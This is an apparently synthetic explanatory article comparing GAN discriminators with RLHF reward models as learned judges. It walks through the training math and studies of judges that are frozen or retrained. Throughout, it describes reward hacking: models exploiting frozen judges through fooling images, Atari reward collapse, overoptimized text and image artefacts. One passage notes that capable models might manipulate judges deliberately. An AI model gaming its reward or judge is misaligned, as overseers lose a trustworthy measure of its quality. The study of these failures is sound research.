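# Generative adversarial training as a model of a learned judge that retrains against exploitation

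## GANs, reward models and the argument that links them

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tried it on handwritten digits, faces and small natural images.

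Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains one model against another. People compare outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Training then adjusts a second model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe RLHF as a standard method for making language models more helpful and less harmful.

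Discriminators and reward models are both judges, learned models that supply the score used in training. A judge stands in for a standard that is too slow or costly to apply at every training step, and it copies that standard imperfectly. Exploitation occurs when the learner uses the judge's errors to raise its score with outputs that are no better by the standard itself. A discriminator keeps retraining on the generator's latest samples, so samples that exploit an error can soon become training examples. Engineers usually train a reward model once and then hold it fixed, which makes it a frozen judge. They could retrain it too, and the GAN is the obvious precedent for expecting that to help.

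### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Counterfeiters can usually study real banknotes, but the generator, as Creswell, White and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, has no direct access to real images and learns only through the discriminator. The discriminator sees both real and generated images, and nobody has to label them because the training program knows where each one came from.

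Write $z$ for a draw of random noise, $G(z)$ for the sample that the generator makes from it, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate that $x$ is real. The two networks then play a game over a single quantity, the value function:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages over real data and rises as the discriminator assigns real images probabilities closer to 1. The second averages over generated samples and rises as the discriminator assigns them probabilities closer to 0. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a perfect discriminator would bring $V$ to zero, while one that assigns ½ to every input gives $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to increase $V$ and the generator's to decrease it. Only the second term depends on the generator,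 and only through $D$.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternate the updates. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of noise and a small batch of real data, and move the discriminator one step up the gradient of $V$. Do this $k$ times.
2. Draw fresh noise and move the generator one step down the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, one discriminator update per generator update, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit. Alternating updates keeps the discriminator near its best response as long as the generator changes slowly enough. The researchers warn that if the generator trains too much between discriminator updates, it can start mapping many different noise inputs to the same output.

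In practice they also changed the generator's objective, from minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ to maximising $\log D(G(z))$. Early in training the samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. The original objective is almost flat there, so the generator gets very little gradient. For a sample that the discriminator gives a 1% chance of being real, both objectives push the discriminator's raw output (before conversion into a probability) in the same direction, but the slope is 0.01 for the original and 0.99 for the new one. The new objective, called the non-saturating loss, keeps the same fixed point. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, observes that the game is then no longer zero-sum and that the change is purely practical, meant to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

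### How RLHF trains

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the RLHF loop on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned from those choices while the policy trained on the rewards it predicted. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious hand-written reward.

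People supply choices and the policy needs numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the two. For a prompt $x$ and two candidate outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $r$ for the reward model's score, it reads:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where a difference in points likewise predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scores have no natural zero, and a high score means only "better than the alternatives in the data".

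The formula is a convenient but inexact model of how people choose. It implies that they almost always pick the higher-scoring option when the gap in scores is large, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. Yu and colleagues list several alternative formulas, including one that gives more weight to critical moments in a sequence of actions.

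*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to language models that summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started as a language model that had already learned to write summaries, with its output replaced by a single number. The policy, a copy of the same starting model, wrote whole summaries and received one score for each. The algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then made high-scoring summaries more likely. Human raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate written summaries, to the references 43% of the time.

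The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a cost for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the summary's probability under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the initial policy. If the policy has become a hundred times as likely to write a certain summary, the natural logarithm of the fraction is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ set at 0.1 that summary loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in units called nats. This is why the term is called the KL penalty.

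Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit overoptimisation, where the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. The starting point normally stays fixed throughout training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training.

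A KL penalty and a retrained judge address the same weakness in different ways. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the judge has data, while retraining collects new data in the region to which the policy has moved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combines a KL penalty with an online variant that periodically retrains the reward model on fresh samples.

### The two loops side by side

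| | GAN | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Model under training | Generator | Policy |
| What the judge learns from | Real data and the generator's current samples, with automatic labels | Human comparisons between outputs |
| How often the judge changes | Every round | Usually never after policy training begins; in some projects, after new batches of comparisons |
| What reaches the learner | The score and its gradient | The score only |

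The difference in the last row comes from the kind of data and has little to do with the kind of judge. An image generator can follow a gradient that shows, for every pixel, which small change would raise the score. Text can't be adjusted this way because there are no intermediate steps between one word and the next, so a language model has to try out whole outputs and make the high-scoring ones more probable. *Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (2025) cites SeqGAN, a 2017 GAN for sequences whose generator learns by the same kind of trial and error. The rows that do separate the two methods concern where the judge's training data comes from and how often the judge receives more of it.

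Some recent systems have features from both columns. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a student language model to match a stronger teacher whose internal probabilities are unavailable. Its judge is a discriminator in the GAN sense, updated continually against the student's current answers. It is also a reward model in the RLHF sense, since it learns by the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's. No person compares the answers, because the teacher's is better by definition.

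### The discriminator as a reward that changes

Goodfellow had already described GANs in these terms in a 2016 tutorial at a machine-learning conference, where he wrote that the generator learns by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator produces an image from a draw of noise and receives a reward, which is a function of a single number, $D(G(z))$. Nobody tells it which image it should have produced. Each sample is a complete episode with its own reward, much as each summary is in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. Goodfellow names two differences from ordinary reinforcement learning: the generator has access to the gradient of its reward, and the reward function changes because the discriminator learns in response to the generator.

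On this reading, a GAN is already reinforcement learning with a continually updated reward model. Goodfellow adds that the discriminator can equally be seen as a teacher, since it estimates how the generator's distribution differs from the data and passes that estimate to the generator. Work on reward models has also borrowed from GANs. Christiano and colleagues knew that their reward would change during training as new comparisons came in, so they chose a family of learning algorithms that had already worked with changing rewards. They cite a GAN-like method for imitating experts as the precedent.

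For one type of problem the kinship is exact. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from demonstrations by an expert. Yu and colleagues set out a result from 2016, by Chelsea Finn and others, which builds the reward $R$ into the discriminator:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of actions, $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the generator produces it, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. Training this discriminator with the usual GAN loss, to separate the expert's behaviour from the generator's, is equivalent to fitting the reward. This result is for demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour. It does not automatically carry over to RLHF, because RLHF learns from comparisons that rank two outputs, and both may be bad.

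### The 2016 proposal for adversarial reward functions

The idea that a reward function should actively resist being gamed is nearly as old as the GAN. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss reward hacking, their term for gaming a formal objective. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. They attribute part of the problem to the fact that the learner may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that cannot respond to attempts to game it. They suggest that a reward function might be much harder to fool if it were itself an agent that could explore the environment. It could search for situations that the learner rates highly and a human labels as poor, which they say is reminiscent of GANs.

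The proposal by Amodei and colleagues goes beyond a GAN, whose discriminator trains on whatever samples the generator produces and does no searching of its own. They also say the checker must be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they do not specify. RLHF has not generally been set up to meet that condition even in the crudest sense, which is size. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model and the policy were the same size.

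In the same list of remedies, Amodei and colleagues also suggest the opposite, "reward pretraining", which means learning a reward function in advance and then fixing it. They offer this as a defence where the agent can influence its own reward. A judge that keeps learning from the learner's behaviour can be shaped by that behaviour. They concede that freezing the judge rules out later correction and may open other weaknesses, so the choice between a frozen and a retrained judge was a trade-off from the start. A year later, Amodei and one of those colleagues, Paul Christiano, chose retraining in their work on RLHF, where they reported that feedback gathered during training stops the policy from exploiting the learned reward.

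### The argument in four premises

The case for carrying the lesson of GANs over to RLHF is seldom written out in full. It needs four premises:

1. A model that trains hard enough against a frozen judge will exploit it.
2. Retraining the judge on the learner's latest outputs closes the exploits that the learner has found.
3. Outputs that still score well against such a judge are good by the intended standard.
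4. Reward models refreshed during RLHF share the features that make this work in a GAN.

If all four are true, a developer who regularly retrains a reward model can keep optimising against it without the exploitation that tends to occur with a frozen one.

The claim about frozen judges is the least controversial. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on external benchmarks eventually fell. They also report that reinforcement learning for language models has largely moved to verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of a mathematical answer, which sustain much longer optimisation. That narrows the argument to tasks like counselling, where no program can check the answer and training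 has to rely on someone's preferences.

Retraining closes an exploit only if the exploit appears in the judge's new training data with the right label. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies judges used in teacher-student distillation, shows that the discriminator's reward depends explicitly on which of the student's outputs serve as the bad examples. A GAN automatically labels the generator's outputs as fake, but in RLHF a person has to notice the fault for the exploit to be labelled correctly.

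For GANs, a proof supports the step from "still scores well" to "good". Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the game has one solution, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and "good" in it means resembling the data. RLHF is usually meant to produce outputs better than the examples, which the proof does not cover.

The argument depends most on its last premise, and views of that premise differ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) supports it most strongly. It treats repeated RLHF as a game in which one player fits the reward model to all the human data so far and the other finds the policy that scores highest, and it argues that the whole process is implicitly an attempt to solve a minimax objective. But it acknowledges that the gap between true and learned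 reward is unknown in RLHF and that human feedback has to fill it in. A GAN's value function has no such unknown term. Its reference signal, meaning the outside source from which a retraining judge learns what is right, is a stock of real data that the program can sample at will.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) updates its language model and reward model in alternation, as in a GAN, without additional human annotation, and reports gains in helpfulness and harmlessness over existing methods. Because this requires no new labels, the reward model can be refreshed often. However, the human part of the reference signal stays fixed while the policy changes, so nobody labels new kinds of faults that the original annotators never saw.

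All four premises are about exploitation, which is easy to confuse with two other ways joint training fails. In exploitation, individual outputs score well but are poor by the intended standard. In mode collapse, each output may be good, but the generator produces only a few kinds. In instability, the two models keep undoing each other's progress and training never settles. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) added a co-trained discriminator to a system that plays chords along with a musician, to stop reward hacking. The changing reward destabilised the optimisation, and the discriminator needed an adaptive update schedule.

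## Exploiting a judge that stays fixed

The case for retraining a judge starts from the claim that a model trained hard enough against a frozen judge will exploit it. Part of that claim follows from arithmetic, and the rest depends on how neural networks score inputs unlike any they trained on.

### The best response to a frozen judge

A frozen judge gives every possible output $x$ a fixed score $s(x)$. For this purpose a generator is just a probability distribution $p$ over outputs, and training raises its expected score:

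$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$$

The expression is linear in $p$, so moving probability $\epsilon$ from output $a$ to output $b$ changes the total by $\epsilon\,(s(b) - s(a))$, however common $b$ already is. The generator can therefore improve as long as any probability remains on an output that scores below the maximum. The optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or outputs if several tie. Suppose two outputs score 0.90 and 0.89. An even mix of them averages 0.895, so the generator gains 0.005 by dropping the second entirely.

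Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) state in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against any fixed discriminator produces only the sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. This holds for both the original and the non-saturating loss, since both improve whenever the discriminator's output $D$ rises. An ordinary GAN holds the discriminator fixed during each generator step, so Metz and colleagues describe every such step as a partial collapse towards a single point.

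Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same optimum for a language model trained only to maximise reward. They add that the optimum would be the same even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and the model would then repeat one excellent text forever. Concentrating on the top-scoring output is therefore exploitation only if that output is bad by the standard the judge stands in for, which can't be determined from the algebra.

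### Where a neural network's highest scores lie

Training pushes a network's scores towards accuracy only at and near its training examples, which are a tiny part of what an optimiser can search. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in that format, has 60,000 training images. If the network's score is much too high anywhere else, a strong enough search for the maximum will tend to end up there.

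For one common family of networks, the scores far from the data are predictably extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Their proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw score for every class is a linear function of the input.
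2. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate with distance, so for almost any direction one class pulls ahead of the others without limit. Its probability approaches 100%.

If two classes start with equal scores and one gains 0.1 points on the other per unit of distance the input moves, the network gives the leading class a probability of 73% after 10 units and 99.995% after 100, although the input has only moved further from anything in the training data.

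The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values can't. It also does not cover the transformers that serve as reward models for text. It does show that a classifier can be highly confident about an input that does not resemble known examples. Hein and colleagues also prove that an older type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the data. Overconfidence on such inputs therefore depends on the architecture and training.

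### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration on real classifiers. The researchers took two already trained networks and searched for images that these networks would label with high confidence. One network was a digit classifier trained on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.94%, and the other was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes.

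Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, picks one of these at random, alters it slightly and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the current best, it replaces that image. They encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding treats every pixel as a separate number and starts from random noise. The indirect encoding uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

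On MNIST, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59%, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly. AlexNet's median on all real photographs was 60.3%.

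Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in whatever direction raised the chosen class's probability. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, yet the network assigned them to the chosen class with 99.99% confidence. A GAN generator uses its discriminator's gradient in a similar way.

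The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, which the indirect encoding could produce. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same encoding to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and the results included objects that both humans and AlexNet could name. When a frozen network did the selecting instead, evolution mostly produced unrecognisable patterns.

These patterns shared some features with the objects the classifier took them for. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Removing extra copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence slightly, so the repetition itself was raising the score. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from another. The region it assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the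 part that real examples occupy, and an image deep inside that region scores well without having the object's other properties.

Averaging the scores of three frozen judges, networks with different architectures, did not stop this. Evolution still found images that received an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested judges whose scores, unlike a classifier's confidence, were meant to serve as rewards. The agents first imitated an expert player in nine games, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of play. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the real game score, which the agent never received. Exploitation is easy to measure in this setup because the true objective,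 the game score, is known exactly.

In the normal procedure, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, up to 6,800 in all, while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues then took the finished reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step.

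In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. The other six games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) showed no comparable collapse in this experiment, although Christiano and colleagues had reported trouble with a frozen reward model in Pong the year before. Strong optimisation against a frozen judge thus led to severe exploitation in only a third of the games.

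The three games are the ones that Ibarz and colleagues added to the usual test set because they require difficult exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also rare, so most pairs of clips contain none and the reward model learns little from comparing them. Comparisons also don't record the size of the difference, so 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The learned rewards matched the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, and Ibarz and colleagues say that badly timed rewards made some games exploitable.

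A reward model's fit to its labels was a poor predictor of whether an agent would exploit it. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss stayed fairly close to the minimum the labels allowed. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, mostly because the labels distinguished between nearly identical clips, but Enduro was not among the failures. A good fit shows that the reward model is accurate on the play it was trained on, but the new agent could play differently.

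### How true quality rises and then falls

In Atari the damage was either obvious or absent. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it builds up in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model, which stayed frozen, and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

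They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, called best-of-$n$, leaves the policy alone, samples $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

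$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The starting policy scores zero by definition. Each $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and each $\beta$ describes how strongly exploitation reduces the gain (these are unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the strength of a KL penalty). All four constants are fitted to the data and depend on the size of the small reward model and how many comparisons it learned from. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

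Setting the slope to zero gives the point at which further optimisation starts to lower quality. For best-of-$n$ this is $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. If $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$, for example, quality peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, and the gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

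Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after looking at data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

One of their examples illustrates the curve with a single question, which asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the policy, a small reward model scored a sponge highest. Out of 30, it favored something used for stirring liquid, and out of 100, a confused description of a tornado. The small model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered at much larger $n$. The smooth curves only appear in averages over many questions.

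Gao and colleagues separate two causes. The first is ordinary noise. If the judge's score is true quality plus an independent random error, choosing high scores partly means choosing errors that happen to raise the score. When quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. Noise of this kind would therefore slow the rise in true quality but would never make quality fall.

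They attribute the fall to outputs outside the judge's training data. If longer answers are always better within that data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where readers benefit. This is a milder version, in text, of the problem with the fooling images.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that the pattern could fail for more capable models, which might manipulate a judge deliberately.

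*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in methods that train a policy directly on a set of comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Recurring artefacts in image generators

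Frozen judges are still in use, and models still exploit them. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, against several judges. One predicts which images people like, another is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and a third is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt. They also trained it against the first two together.

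The preference model led to garish, oversaturated colours, while the other two judges led to plain scenes built around a single object. Every judge and the combination also led to broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one that contained such artefacts, and scored them with eight existing judges. The preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely above chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward, the most accurate of the eight, reached only 68%, counting ties as half. These judges mostly failed to penalise broken structure, whereas the classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues fooled had rewarded nonsense. A policy can exploit this failure too, because it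 loses nothing by sacrificing a quality that doesn't affect its score.

The images still improved in some respects. On an outside benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score rose from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48 with each of the three judges. The larger model started at 0.55 and fell to 0.47 with the preference model and 0.52 with the detector, but rose to 0.58 with the third judge. A model that starts out weak can apparently gain more from a flawed judge than it loses through exploitation.

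Other work reports similar failures in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures, exaggerated local patterns and a loss of variety. It attributes these partly to applying the same reward at every denoising step, which lets the model collect reward repeatedly for the same shortcut. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), preference rewards drew the model towards a few favoured styles and colours. Verifiable rewards usually did worse, with missing backgrounds and repeated structures that could appear very early in training. Baldo and colleagues found verifiable rewards much safer for language models. A program can confirm a mathematical answer, but no simple check covers everything that makes a picture good, so that advantage evidently depends on the check covering most of what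 matters.

### Limiting how far the model can go

All of these failures involve a lot of optimisation, so the simplest remedy is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the benefit. But the judge's score keeps rising past the peak, so the developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop.

A KL penalty changes the optimum itself. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is no longer a single point:

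$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every output that was possible at the start remains possible, and those with higher rewards become more common.

How much this protects against exploitation depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model produces a certain bad output once in a million attempts, and the judge overrates it by 3 points compared with everything else. At $\beta = 0.5$ its weight grows about 400-fold, but it remains rare, at roughly one output in 2,500. At $\beta = 0.1$ its weight grows by a factor of ten trillion, and it makes up almost all of the model's outputs. A penalty strong enough to hold back the largest errors also holds back real improvements of the same size, because the formula uses the judge's score rather than the output's true quality.

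In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, even when they varied the penalty. The penalty made training settle sooner, much as early stopping would. At a given distance, it raised the frozen judge's score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reaches much the same conclusion for images. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar exploitation once they had reached similar rewards, so the penalty mainly changed how long they took to reach those rewards.

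### A fixed judge that is harder to exploit

The other option is to build a better judge before freezing it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, repeated something very close to Nguyen and colleagues' gradient ascent and got recognisable pictures of dogs, birds and many other things. The main difference was in how they had trained the classifier. An ordinary classifier minimises its average error on the training images. Theirs minimised the error on the worst version of each image within a small distance:

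$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $x$ is a training image with the correct label $y$, $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the error and $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of size at most $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the error, then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. This makes the classifier rely less on faint patterns that people don't notice, so raising its score requires visible changes such as adding fur or feathers.

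To generate an image, Santurkar and colleagues sampled a blurry starting image from a simple statistical model of the class, then followed the classifier's gradient while staying within a fixed distance of the start. On ImageNet this limit was 40, compared with 3 for the changes used in training, so the classifier's good behaviour extended well beyond the range covered in training.

The robust classifier's images had a higher Inception Score than those of BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time, at 259 to 233. This common measure rewards images that another classifier labels confidently. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the higher score is partly an artefact, because images optimised for one classifier tend to get confident labels from others as well. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones as a group, and lower is better. It was 36.0 for the robust classifier's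 images and 7.4 for BigGAN's. The robust classifier's images were recognisable, but as a collection they resembled real photographs much less than BigGAN's did.

This classifier was right only 45% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% for AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had easily fooled. The less accurate network was the better judge to optimise against, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary data does not measure how well it withstands optimisation.

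Robust training does not remove every shortcut a classifier learns from its data. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier that separates horses from zebras to be robust under a different definition of a small change. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses no longer worked properly.

A judge can also be hardened in advance in other ways. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the point where the classifier was most confident, and penalised that confidence. The classifier became much less confident far from the data and lost little ordinary accuracy. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that reward models tend to be unreliable where their loss landscape is sharp, meaning that it changes abruptly. Training image generators with gradients from a smoothed version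 of the reward model reduced exploitation.

The claim about frozen judges is therefore false in general. It holds for ordinarily trained judges under strong optimisation, though not in every task. The clearest counterexample, Santurkar and colleagues' classifier, got its strength from a process much like co-adaptation. During training, an attacker kept searching for inputs that fooled the current version of the classifier, which was then trained on those inputs. Santurkar and colleagues froze the classifier only after this training.

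## How retraining the discriminator removes an exploit

Unlike Santurkar and colleagues' classifier, a GAN's discriminator keeps training throughout the generator's training. The argument for co-adaptation depends on the assumption that this removes each exploit soon after the generator finds it. A short calculation shows why this happens with an idealised discriminator, but real networks meet the calculation's conditions only roughly, and experiments on them have had mixed results.

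### The best discriminator for a given generator

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how a perfect discriminator would score. Hold the generator fixed and write $p_g(x)$ for the probability that it produces $x$. The value function then becomes a single integral over all possible inputs:

$$V(D,G) = \int \left[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\right]dx$$

If the discriminator can take any shape at all, its score for one input places no limit on its score for another, so it can maximise the bracket separately at every $x$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two probabilities at that input and $y$ for the score. The expression $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ has slope $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is positive when $y$ is small, negative when $y$ is large and zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. The best score is therefore:

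$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

In this formula, an image's optimal score depends on how often the generator currently makes images like it, so the score changes when the generator does, even if the image stays the same.

Suppose that 0.1% of the real images contain some artefact, such as a smear of colour across a face, and treat all other images as one group. The best discriminator's scores then depend on how common the artefact is in the generator's output:

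| Generated images with the artefact | Score with the artefact | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the generator hardly ever produces the artefact, so an image that contains it is probably real and scores 0.91. This discriminator is the best possible one against the current generator, but if it were frozen, the generator could raise its average score from 0.50 to 0.91 by putting the artefact in every image. If the discriminator retrains once half of the generated images have the artefact, the score for images with the artefact falls to 0.002, because only one in 501 of them is now real. Images without the artefact score 0.67, so the generator can raise its score by leaving the artefact out.

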